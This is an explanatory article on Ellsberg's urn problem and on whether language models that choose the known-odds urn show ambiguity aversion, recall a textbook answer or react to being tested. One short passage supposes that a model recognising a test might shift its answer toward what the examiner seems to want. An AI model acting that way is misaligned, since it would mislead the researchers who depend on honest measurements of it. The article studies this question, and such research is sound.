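# Textbook recognition and test awareness in AI experiments on ambiguity aversion

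## Ellsberg's problem and what a model's answer can show

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds, in a pattern that no single assignment of probabilities can explain. The idea goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which sets out a few imaginary bets on coloured balls. "Ambiguity" here means uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown. The winner of a cricket match is ambiguous to someone who has never heard of cricket, whereas a coin toss is only risky, because its odds are known. Economists and psychologists have since run versions of the bets in dozens of experiments with people. More recently, researchers have tried them on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models usually take the known odds too. Whether this shows that the models dislike unknown odds depends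 on which bets the researchers offered and how they offered them.

### The two urns and the three colours

Ellsberg's problem involves two urns, each holding 100 balls. Each ball is red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour, while the unknown urn could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A player bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches and nothing if it doesn't.

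Ellsberg asked people which colour they would rather bet on within each urn, and most had no preference. He then asked which urn they would rather draw from when betting on red, and which when betting on black. The largest group preferred the known urn for both colours. Some were indifferent, and a small minority preferred the unknown urn both times.

That last pair of answers is the strange one. Suppose the player has a single prior, meaning one definite probability for each outcome. Write *p* for the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, so that black has probability 1 − *p*. Give $100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, and the expected utility of a bet is just its chance of winning. Then:

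- preferring the known urn for red means 0.5 > *p*;
- preferring the known urn for black means 0.5 > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 0.5.

Red and black would each need a probability under one half, but the two must add up to one. Caution with money doesn't explain the choices either. Every bet has the same two prizes, so the player's feelings about money don't affect the comparison.

The proof needs strict preferences. Someone who puts *p* at exactly 0.5 is indifferent between the urns and might choose the known one both times to break the tie. Making the known urn slightly worse solves this problem. Ellsberg reported that many people still choose it for a bet on red when it holds 49 red balls and 51 black. If a player chooses the known urn for both colours, with 49 winning balls each time, their probabilities for red and black in the unknown urn must add up to less than 0.98.

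His other problem uses one urn of 90 balls: 30 red, and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The player first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". People very often pick red, then "black or yellow". The first choice implies that the probability of black is below 1/3. The second implies that the probability of "red or yellow" is below 2/3, and since red is exactly 1/3, yellow must also be below 1/3. These probabilities are inconsistent, because black and yellow together make up 2/3 of the urn. The pattern violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, under which if two bets pay the same when yellow comes up, that shared payment should not affect the choice between them.

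### Why one colour is not enough

If a player in the two-urn problem is offered only the bet on red and chooses the known urn, this proves very little. The player may have a pessimistic single prior, one that gives the offered bet less than an even chance. A player who thinks the unknown urn has a 0.4 chance of giving red would choose the known urn by ordinary reasoning. Offering a bet on black tests for this, because the same player would give black a 0.6 chance in the unknown urn and should switch to it.

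Another approach lets players choose their own colour. Whatever *p* is, at least one of the two colours has an even chance or better, so nobody with a single prior should strictly prefer the known urn. But players can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to pick the colour, because they then win with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever the urn contains. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, trace this argument to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and they assigned colours in their own experiment because of it.

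### Holding several priors at once

If no single prior fits the usual answers, a set of priors might. A player with a set of priors holds several probability assignments at once, without giving them weights. For example, the player might think the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7 and be unwilling to say more. Under the maxmin rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989, the player works out the worst expected value of each bet over the set and chooses the bet whose worst value is highest.

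A bet on red from the unknown urn is worth $30 in the worst case, where the chance of red is 0.3. A bet on black is also worth $30 in its worst case, where the chance of red is 0.7 and the chance of black is therefore 0.3. A bet on either color from the known urn is worth $50, so the player chooses the known urn both times. The two choices don't contradict each other, because the two worst cases come from different members of the set.

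| Player's view of red in the unknown urn | Urn for a bet on red | Urn for a bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior of 0.5 | Either | Either |
| Pessimistic single prior of 0.4 | Known | Unknown |
| Set of priors from 0.3 to 0.7, with the maxmin rule | Known | Known |

Ellsberg's own rule was milder. It averages a bet's best-guess value with its worst value, and the weight on the best guess reflects how much the player trusts it. Ellsberg used a weight of one quarter for illustration. With that weight and a best guess of 0.5, the unknown urn in this example scores 0.25 × $50 + 0.75 × $30 = $35, so the player would abandon the known urn only if it held fewer than 35 winning balls. More information should raise the weight and weaken the preference for the known urn. Ellsberg called this conservatism rather than pessimism, because the player does not expect the worst and only acts as though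 it were somewhat more likely than the best guess implies.

### How people choose, and whether they are wrong

People do tend to prefer the known urn, but the tendency is weaker than its fame suggests. Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 40 experiments on the two problems and found that an average of 56.6% of participants counted as ambiguity averse, with a median of 58.5% and a range of 8% to 93%. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in design. The 93% came from a two-colour experiment that did not check for strict preference, and the lowest figures came from a three-colour experiment that did. The average across all the studies with such a check was 51.2%.

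These percentages are the share of people whom researchers classified as ambiguity averse, often from several choices each, not the share of known-urn answers to one question. A group of people who were all indifferent could choose the known urn half the time, or more if they used it to break ties, even though none of them was ambiguity averse. A model's rate of known-urn choices is therefore not directly comparable to the human 57%.

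People also differ from one another. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, one with a known one-in-three chance of paying and two with unknown chances. A theory with several priors gave the better fit for 42.9% of them, and a single probability assignment for 44.8%.

Ellsberg did not think the known-urn pattern was a mistake. He was interested in reasonable people who "neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's axioms, and he reported that a number of them kept their answers after seeing the conflict. Savage was one of them, at least when Ellsberg last tried him. Other eminent theorists, including the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. *From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026) points out that behavioural researchers usually call the pattern a bias, which assumes the standard that Ellsberg was disputing.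 It also describes a third reading, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, on which the player may have no ranking of the two bets. This possibility is easy to overlook with language models, because a prompt that demands one urn or the other will normally get an answer, whether or not the model prefers either.

### Putting the problem to a language model

The researcher writes a prompt that describes the urns and the bets and asks for a choice in a fixed format. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) based their prompts on classic experiments on human judgement and sent each one to each model 100 times. They asked for a choice, a confidence level between 0 and 1, an explanation in under 50 words, and a statement of whether the reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical. They then sorted the answers into rational, human-like and other, using expected utility as the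 standard for rational preferences. Under that scheme "human-like" means irrational, so using the label for Ellsberg's problem means taking a side in the dispute above.

Prompts are repeated because the same prompt can produce different answers. A model draws each small piece of its reply from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random those draws are. At zero the reply barely changes from run to run; Bini and colleagues used 0.5. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also relies on repeated runs, but only after testing whether the model can handle the basic reasoning in the game. For Ellsberg's problem, the natural summary is the share of runs in which the model chooses the known urn. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used this measure, offering a choice between a known 50% chance and an unknown mixture and varying the size of the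 prize.

A hundred runs of one model on one wording are not much like a hundred people, though it is convenient to treat each run as one participant, as Bini and colleagues do. More runs shrink the sampling error, which at 100 runs is about 5 percentage points for a share near one half, but they cannot show whether a different wording would have produced a different answer.

Separate runs create a subtler problem for the test of both colours. Because each run starts afresh, a model offered red in one prompt and black in another could give whichever bet it is offered a 0.4 chance, take the known urn every time, and never contradict itself within a run. A proper test puts both bets in one prompt, about the same urn. Bini and colleagues do put paired questions into a single prompt, but their instructions tell the model to treat each scenario as completely separate. In a two-urn problem, that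 instruction would again allow a pessimistic single prior to explain the model's choices.

Separate runs can still be informative if the colour on offer does not affect the model's prior. The prior may vary from run to run, but the probabilities of red and black can never both be below one half in the same run. Ties aside, the share of red runs in which the model chooses the known urn and the corresponding share of black runs therefore cannot add up to more than 100%. A model that chose the known urn in 90% of runs for each colour would total 180%, far more than random variation in a single prior could produce.

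The analysis matters as much as the prompt. Helzner collected 1,500 choices among urn bets from each of two models, at five temperatures, and states that the study does not test ambiguity aversion. The statistical method assumes a single prior for every bet, including the ambiguous ones, so it could not detect a model that used a set of priors.

Even a well-built test of both colours can have confounds, which are other features of an experiment that accompany the one under study and could produce the same result. If the known urn always appears first, for instance, a habit of choosing the first option will look like ambiguity aversion, so Helzner showed each problem in three different orders. Human experiments have a less obvious confound. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that somebody else usually knows the odds that the player doesn't, and it is sensible to avoid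 betting against someone better informed. When Chen removed that imbalance and left the odds unknown, participants preferred the ambiguous bet.

Experiments on language models have two further confounds, contamination and test awareness. Contamination is the presence of a test problem, or discussion of it, in a model's training data. Ellsberg's problem has been in print since 1961, usually with the typical answer and an explanation, so probably every large model has been trained on it. That alone does not show where a model's answer came from, since a student who has read about the urns can still have a real preference between them. Test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It need not involve distrust, but it might shift the answer towards whatever the examiner seems to want, or towards caution.

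There are three possible explanations for a model choosing the known urn. It may be avoiding unknown odds, as a set of priors and the maxmin rule describe. It may be recalling a published problem rather than evaluating the choice on offer, which is textbook recognition. Or it may suspect a trap or test and assume, for example, that someone has stacked the unknown urn against whichever colour it bets on. All three can lead the model to choose the known urn for both red and black. Testing both colours can therefore detect a single pessimistic prior about the unknown urn, but it cannot distinguish between these three explanations.

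## The case that models really avoid unknown odds

The most direct explanation for a model choosing the urn with known odds is that it has a disposition to avoid unknown odds, meaning a tendency that depends on the missing odds themselves. This tendency should appear wherever the odds are missing, with or without urns, and disappear once the model learns them. It need not involve any feeling of dislike. The main evidence for it comes from experiments in which models nearly always chose the known urn.

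### Both colours in one prompt

Bini and colleagues put Ellsberg's two-urn problem to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the results are out of date, but the design still matters because it pays on both colours.

In the prompt, Urn C holds 100 balls in a known mix of colours and Urn U holds 100 in an unknown mix. In Scenario A the model chooses between R1, which pays $20 for a red ball from Urn C, and R2, which pays $20 for a red ball from Urn U. Scenario B offers the same two bets on black, labelled B1 and B2. All four models chose Urn C for both colours in all 100 runs.

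Paying on both colours would normally rule out a pessimistic single prior, but the opening instruction to treat the scenarios as completely separate weakens the test, because a model could assume a fresh urn for each bet. Still, most readers would take both bets to be about the same urn. Scenario B doesn't describe the urns again, so the model has to look back at Scenario A to find out what Urn C and Urn U contain. The prompt also introduces Scenario B only as "an alternative scenario", whereas the other two-part prompts repeat the instruction about separateness there.

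Ties are a bigger problem. The prompt doesn't let the model answer that it is indifferent, doesn't make the known urn (Urn C) slightly worse, and lists that urn first both times. A model with a single prior of 0.5 that broke each tie at random would choose Urn C twice in only a quarter of runs, so random tie-breaking can't plausibly explain 100 out of 100. A fixed rule could, such as "take the first option" or "take the option with stated odds".

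Another question in the same study counts against the first of those rules. It offered a 50% chance of $1,000, listed first, or a sure $500, listed second. The two have the same expected value, and all four models took the sure $500 every time, so they were not following a rule of taking the first option when expected values tied. Their answers fit the second rule if we broaden it to "when the values are equal, take the less uncertain option".

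Ellsberg's question was also the only one of the study's 16 on which all four models gave the typical human answer, choosing the known urn, in every run. Questions about loss aversion and about waiting a day for an extra $10 are well-known demonstrations of human bias too, but on those, in every run, GPT-4 gave the answer that Bini and colleagues classed as rational. GPT-4's choice of the known urn therefore did not come from a general habit of answering as people do.

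### Could training produce the disposition?

A disposition to avoid unknown odds would be easier to believe in if we knew where it came from, and Bini and colleagues suggest a possible source. They found that, across the six questions about preferences, newer large models gave human-like answers about 27 percentage points more often than older models did. They conjecture that part of the reason is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly.

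If the people judging a model's advice favour caution, the model may learn to steer towards options whose odds it can state. This avoidance of unknown odds would be a real disposition, and it could develop even if the model had never seen an urn problem.

However, Bini and colleagues did not test the conjecture. They list human feedback in the training of all twelve models, so feedback could explain the trend only if its amount or style differed between the older and newer ones. The newer models also generally had more training data, which may have included more discussion of Ellsberg. A better test would compare one model's choices on the same bets before and after the feedback stage.

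Bini and colleagues also tried to make the models more rational by adding a sentence that asked them to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by an average of 4.3 percentage points across twelve models and all six preference questions. That average doesn't show how much answers to Ellsberg's problem changed. Even if the other five questions had shown no change, the share of rational answers to Ellsberg's problem would have risen by only about 26 points.

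A model with an even prior would have no reason to change its answer, so keeping it doesn't necessarily show a stubborn preference. As Helzner (2026) explains in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, expected utility theory permits any option that ties for the highest value.

### GPT-4 on Ellsberg and Allais

If models avoid unknown odds in particular, they should behave differently when every probability is known. *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* makes this comparison by giving GPT-4 Ellsberg's problem and an older one from the economist Maurice Allais, whose odds are all known.

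In one version of Allais's problem, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When both chances are divided by four, many of the same people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility theory rules out this reversal, because dividing both chances by the same number shouldn't change which bet is better. GPT-4 avoided the inconsistency in this kind of problem and in a second kind, where the two options share a common outcome, but it failed on Ellsberg's problem.

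A specific aversion to unknown odds would produce this pattern. The pattern also counts against the idea that GPT-4 just repeats famous human mistakes, since Allais's problem is about as famous as Ellsberg's. ChatGPT also showed ambiguity aversion in a broader set of 18 bias tests, The Debrief reported.

The contrast with Allais may not be reliable. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* reports that GPT violated expected utility on Allais's problem, in the opposite direction from people. The two results might differ because of the model version or the wording, but it would be risky to rely heavily on GPT-4 having passed one paradox and failed the other.

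GPT-4 also changed its answer to Ellsberg's problem, and succeeded, once the researchers gave it general principles for choosing rationally. This doesn't prove that the original preference was fake. People give up real preferences after hearing a good argument, and a default can be real even if an instruction overrides it. But GPT-4 may just have been following the principles it was given. A useful control would be to supply the maxmin rule instead, or principles irrelevant to the choice. If GPT-4 followed whichever rule it had just read, its answers with the principles would mostly measure how readily it follows instructions.

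### Random order, but only one colour

Tak and colleagues fixed one weakness of the two-urn prompt by putting the options in random order. Their known urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and their unknown urn holds 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. They varied the prize over a fixed grid (it is $30 in their sample prompt) and drew the wording from several templates.

The experiments used openly available models: Alibaba's Qwen3 in two sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1, and Olmo3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. They ran the Qwen3 models with and without "thinking", which is written reasoning before the answer, and compared a thinking version of Olmo3 with an ordinary instruction-following one. Most of the models chose the urn with known odds close to 100% of the time.

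Tak and colleagues switched off random sampling, so the high rates reflect agreement across wordings, orders and prizes rather than repeated draws from a single prompt. This agreement is better evidence of a stable tendency, although the model still chose between urns each time.

Tak and colleagues found that the instruction-following version of Olmo3-7B, which seemed to be an exception, was mostly following the order of the options. Because that order was randomised, its choices split almost evenly between the urns, which made it look neutral.

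The main weakness of this experiment is that only red pays, so a model could choose the known urn simply because it believes red is less likely in the unknown one. Bini and colleagues paid on both colours but always listed the known urn first, while Tak and colleagues randomised the order but paid on only one colour. The two studies tested different models, so no single model has passed both checks across them.

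Tak and colleagues describe the models' ambiguity aversion as far stronger than typical human levels. It is certainly more consistent, but that doesn't show how strong it is. A player who would give up only a cent to avoid the unknown urn and one who would give up half the prize would both choose the known urn every time if it cost nothing extra. To measure strength, the experimenter has to make the known urn worse and see when the player switches.

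### Is it just caution?

With thinking on, Qwen3-4B, the smaller Qwen3 model, strongly preferred the known urn, and Tak and colleagues have good evidence that a general dislike of uncertainty doesn't explain this. When the model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with stated odds, it switched sharply to the gamble once it had the higher expected value. The model valued money almost in proportion to the amount and weighted outcomes nearly in line with their stated probabilities. It also showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

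This is probably the best argument for a disposition aimed at unknown odds in particular, but it has a gap in the same place as before. In the choices that tested the model's response to expected value, the gamble was always worth 5% to 15% more or less than the sure amount. In Ellsberg's problem, the two bets have equal expected value for anyone with an even prior. A model could therefore maximise expected value and use "take the more certain option" only to break ties.

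Tak and colleagues also tried to change this tendency by altering the models' internal activations. Earlier research had found that sadness makes people less ambiguity averse. They identified a direction in the activations associated with sad text and added it while the model was answering. With this change, Qwen3-4B and the thinking version of Olmo3-7B chose the known urn less often. In Qwen3-4B, the effect grew with the strength of the intervention and was largest for the biggest prizes. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to act sad, it chose the known urn modestly more often.

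Adding a direction for sadness involves no mention of Ellsberg or urns, so a human-like change in the choices looks like a change in an underlying attitude. But perfect neutrality on this measure is a 50% rate, which random answers would also produce. Tak and colleagues found that large enough amounts of fear made the same model less responsive to expected value, so some of the apparent loss of ambiguity aversion could be a loss of accuracy. Offering an unknown urn that was clearly worse would help distinguish the two, because a less ambiguity-averse model should still refuse it, while a less accurate one might not.

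### Newer models and equal values

Experiments on more recent models suggest that tie-breaking should be taken seriously. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 chose a gamble over a sure amount on at least 94% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and on at most 10% when it had the lower one. When the values were equal, most of the models in the study preferred the sure amount, taking the gamble on 11% to 38% of trials.

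Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found something similar. They had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, then estimated the sure amount at which each model would be indifferent. That amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they treat as perfect risk neutrality.

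The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a switch at about 9.5 means that GPT-5.6 generally took the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but preferred a sure 10, which is worth the same as the gamble. So a model can be as close to risk neutral as this test can measure and still take the safer option whenever the two are worth the same. If GPT-5.6 gave each colour in an unknown urn an even chance and treated stated odds as the safer option, it would choose the known urn for both red and black.

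Mikaelson and colleagues also tested four current models with dozens of rewritten prompts. The choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed, but Claude Opus 5's indifference point shifted by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. Claude Opus 5 was also more risk averse than the other leading models, so the trend towards risk neutrality is not universal.

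Neither experiment included a bet with unknown odds, so they can't show whether the newer models are ambiguity averse. But they make it harder to assume that results from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus apply to those models. A newer model might still choose the known urn every time, but only because doing so doesn't lower its expected winnings.

### From a stable answer to a disposition

Some general evidence supports treating a model's choices as preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models against six standard requirements of consistent choice, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). It reports that the models responded to the economic content of the options and not to irrelevant features of their presentation, and concludes that models broadly have stable, measurable preferences.

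But a stable answer isn't always a preference. A model that answers "Paris" 100 times when asked for the capital of France doesn't prefer Paris to Lyon. If a model picks the known urn in all 100 runs, we can be 95% confident that it would do so at least 97% of the time when given the same prompt. The runs don't show which feature of the prompt is responsible. It could equally be the missing odds, the word "urn" or the fact that the bets are otherwise equal.

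The case for a disposition is strongest when we combine the results. Models chose the known urn for both colours, and most of the models in a separate study chose it across different orders, wordings and prizes. At least one of them was not generally cautious, and GPT-4 did not copy people on every famous question. These findings rule out many simple explanations, but not a tie-breaking rule, which could be as stable as a disposition.

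A rule of breaking ties towards known odds would itself be a disposition to avoid unknown odds in a weak sense, since the model would be responding to the missing odds. But an indifferent model that used the rule only to break ties would never accept a worse chance to avoid unknown odds, as an ambiguity-averse model would. Breaking ties this way loses the model nothing, while ambiguity aversion might lead it to turn down a much better option because nobody could give that option a probability.

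### What a real disposition predicts

A reworded problem keeps the odds and payoffs but changes the story. For example, one machine might make equal numbers of red and black tokens, while another makes them in unstated proportions. A model that really avoids unknown odds should still prefer the first machine, whether it is betting on red or black. How often it chooses that machine might vary somewhat between stories, as people's choices do, but the preference should not depend on urns, coloured balls or Ellsberg's phrasing.

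Altered problems give sharper predictions because they change the odds or payoffs so that the famous answer is wrong. The simplest alteration is to remove winning balls from the known urn. The table compares two models. One has a single even prior and breaks ties towards the known urn. The other applies the maxmin rule to a set of priors from 0.3 to 0.7. Each urn holds 100 balls, and the first column applies to whichever colour the model bets on.

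| Winning balls in the known urn | Winning balls in the unknown urn | Even single prior, ties go to the known urn | Set of priors with the maxmin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Unstated | Known | Known |
| 49 | Unstated | Unknown | Known |
| 35 | Unstated | Unknown | Known |
| 25 | Unstated | Unknown | Unknown |
| 50 | Unstated, but at least 60 | Unknown | Unknown |

The second row separates the two models by putting the known urn at a one-ball disadvantage. The point at which a model switches to the unknown urn measures how strong its aversion is. That point should also change with information about the unknown urn. If the model learns that this urn has between 40 and 60 winning balls, the worst case improves from 30 to 40, so the model should switch sooner.

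In the last row, the unknown urn's exact odds are still missing, but even its worst possible mixture beats the known urn. A model that understands the problem and merely avoids unknown odds has no reason to choose the known urn there.

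## The case that models repeat a textbook answer

Models may choose the urn with known odds because their training data contains many examples of people choosing it. If so, the other urn's missing odds matter only because they make the problem recognisable, and a model might not prefer known odds in a choice that looked nothing like Ellsberg's.

Ellsberg's problem is easy to find in print. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reprints a 1985 account of the two urns by the decision researchers Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) retells the problem with black and white balls and a prize of 100 euros, and gives the usual result.

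Repeating a textbook answer would also explain why models agree with one another so much more than people do. The four models tested by Bini and colleagues chose the known urn for both colours in every run, whereas a model that reproduced the spread of human answers would do so in roughly 60% of runs. Textbooks tend to summarise the finding as "people prefer known risks", which leaves out the large minority who don't. A model repeating that summary would choose the known urn every time. A model with a fixed rule for breaking ties would do the same, so the unanimity is consistent with repetition but doesn't prove it.

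### Three routes from text to choice

Training text could lead a model to choose the known urn in at least three ways. The model might recall the problem word for word, along with its answer. It might only associate urns of unknown mix with the statement that people choose the known one. Or it might generally copy whatever a text describes people doing.

Models recall some text word for word. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 US Congress bills, and it completed 344 of the descriptions exactly.

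Famous experiments are good candidates for this kind of recall. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, asked models to reproduce the instructions of two games. In the well-known beauty contest game, players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. In the lesser-known 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. The models reproduced the beauty contest instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time, while the best model reproduced the 11–20 instructions correctly only 2.9% of the time.

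Both games test how many steps ahead a player reasons about an opponent. Earlier studies had found that models matched or beat people at the beauty contest. Gao and colleagues tested models on the more obscure 11–20 game, and most asked for 20 or 19, whereas people typically ask for 17. We would expect that gap if memory had helped models with the famous beauty contest. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some models misread the rules of the 11–20 game. Two versions of Claude 3, for example, assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more.

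Recall is much weaker for ordinary research. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported remembering only 14 of 180 papers, and it got none of their main effect sizes even approximately right. If recall explains any choices in experiments, it probably explains those in a few classics, including Ellsberg's problem.

But word-for-word recall does not easily explain the results of the experiment by Bini and colleagues. In Einhorn and Hogarth's version, R1 is a bet on red from the unknown urn and R2 is a bet on red from the known urn. Bini and colleagues used the same two labels the other way round. A model that had stored "people prefer R2" and repeated it would have chosen the unknown urn, yet all four models chose R1, the known urn, in every run. They must at least have identified which urn had the stated odds.

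The looser link doesn't have this problem, and there is evidence that models can remember material without its exact wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 partially recalled 76.6% of benchmark items in one guessing test and recalled none exactly in another.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, offers a closer parallel from psychology. People tend to take a sure option when a problem describes outcomes as gains and to gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. Bose measured this effect as the difference in how often the sure option was chosen under the two descriptions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B showed almost no effect (0.02) at first, but the effect rose to 0.62 when the prompt named the experiment.

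Naming the experiment produced an even larger effect, 0.79, with invented scenarios in place of the textbook one. A model recalling the published result should have shown the larger effect on the published scenario. Bose suggests the model may instead have learned a general script for how such experiments turn out. There was only one scenario of each type, though, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may not mean much.

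This result is also a problem for the textbook explanation of ambiguity aversion. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B did not follow the script even on the textbook scenario, yet models choose the known urn in prompts that never mention Ellsberg. Perhaps two urns, one with an unknown mix, are enough for a model to recognize the problem. Bose did not test whether an experiment's structure can trigger a script without its name.

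A model doesn't always need to recognize an experiment to give a human-like answer. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) used a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe that leads people to call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. One model identified the source in every run and another in only 5% of runs, yet both reproduced the human pattern almost perfectly. The second model might still have learned the result without being able to name its source, so a model's failure to name Ellsberg wouldn't rule out that it learned its answer from text.

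### The two textbook answers

A model that recognises Ellsberg's problem could repeat either of two textbook answers. One is the typical human choice of the known urn for both colours. The other is expected utility theory's recommendation not to prefer the known urn for both. The two often appear together. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), for instance, describes the preference for known risks as a cognitive bias that can stop people choosing the option with the highest expected value.

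The theory permits either urn when the prior is even, so a model that remembered the theory might choose at random, or take the known urn for one colour and the unknown urn for the other. A researcher would then see little ambiguity aversion, even if the model avoided unknown odds in less familiar choices. Recognising the problem can therefore make a model seem either more or less averse to ambiguity than it is.

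*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) describes a bet that separates the two answers more clearly. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red, and the other holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. The player can bet on white, green or yellow. Under any single prior, at least one of green and yellow has a chance of 50% or more, so white, at 49%, is never the best bet. A model repeating the typical human choice would bet on white, and a model repeating the theory would bet on green or yellow. In either case, the bet would not show how the model chooses when it has no textbook answer to repeat.

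The answer a model retrieves may depend on the prompt. A model may give the theory's answer when asked what a rational agent should do, and the typical human answer when asked "which would you rather have?" This could be why GPT-4 changed its answer to Ellsberg's problem after researchers gave it principles of rational choice.

Giving a model a role also seems to change its answers, but it isn't clear that memory is involved. When Bini and colleagues told twelve models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors, rational answers to the six preference questions fell by 3.9 percentage points. Human-like answers rose by only about 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 played the 11–20 game differently when they told it to be a rational player or a human one. Since GPT-3.5 couldn't reproduce the instructions for that game, a role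 can probably change a model's answers even when there is no famous result to retrieve.

### Copying what people did

The most direct evidence for copying comes from *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026), in which Yechiam and Tarabeih described human choices to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then asked the models to make similar choices themselves. They ran 100 separate sessions per model in each condition.

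The first study had 400 sessions. The prompt introduced two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. Half the sessions included reports that people preferred Tenits, such as choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, and the other half reversed the currencies. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances.

When the sure amount was also 10, so that following the human preference did not reduce the expected value, 37.5% of sessions followed it. When the sure amount was 5, and following the preference halved the expected value, 17.0% still did. Yechiam and Tarabeih report the overall standardised effect size (*d*) as 0.61 in their results and 0.82 in a later comparison, which are conventionally considered medium and large effects, respectively.

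Following the crowd here could be reasonable, because people might have a good reason to prefer one currency. The second study, of another 400 sessions, tried to rule out that explanation. The models were told that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits, with an effect of 0.72, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference for the chosen currency in every session.

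Yechiam and Tarabeih regard this as a failure of logic, but the prompt encouraged the inference. It also stated that people tend to treat the two currencies differently, and a human reader might well have thought the examples illustrated this tendency.

The third study was about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Its 800 sessions described a fictitious experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses to win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. About 60% of people rejected a toss with a $5 loss in one version of the experiment, while about 80% accepted it in the other.

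The models' own choices changed with the report they read. Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse people, but about 0.94 times as heavily after reading about people who sought gains. For GPT-4o, the weights were about 1.24 and 1.07. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made no significant difference, although the larger one would be much better evidence of how people behave.

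In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of one of three real meta-analyses of loss aversion, or no abstract, before deciding on the same coin tosses and three more with larger losses. This took another 800 sessions, and a further 400 repeated the test on GPT-4o alone, using the full papers. The table gives the weight on losses relative to gains for the meta-analyses that found the most and the least loss aversion.

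| Meta-analysis the model read | People in the meta-analysis | GPT-4o, abstract | Qwen, abstract | GPT-4o, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 | 1.52 |
| Little loss aversion | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

GPT-4o accepted 105% more coin tosses after reading the abstract of a meta-analysis that found little loss aversion than after reading the abstract of one that found a lot. For Qwen, the difference was 9%. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, the difference was 51%. A third meta-analysis, in which the human loss-aversion weight was 1.31, led to acceptance rates in between.

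The models copied loss aversion even though the papers they were given described it as a bias. For the textbook explanation to hold, models must do nearly the same thing with Ellsberg's problem. But the prompt in the fourth study included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so part of the effect may just be obedience to that instruction.

All four studies tested loss aversion or a preference between currencies, not ambiguity aversion. They also put the text in the prompt, so they can't show that a model copies something it read in training. The sessions without an abstract suggest that training alone may not be enough to make a model repeat the textbook answer. In those sessions, GPT-4o weighted losses only 1.09 times as heavily as gains, even though loss aversion is one of the best-known findings in behavioural economics and textbooks often put the human figure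 at about 2.

A defender of the textbook explanation could reply that models repeat the textbook answer only when something in the question reminds them of it. A coin toss for a few dollars looks like any other gamble, whereas a pair of urns, one with an unknown mix, almost always refers to Ellsberg's experiment. This reply is plausible, but the explanation then depends on the cue that Bose did not test.

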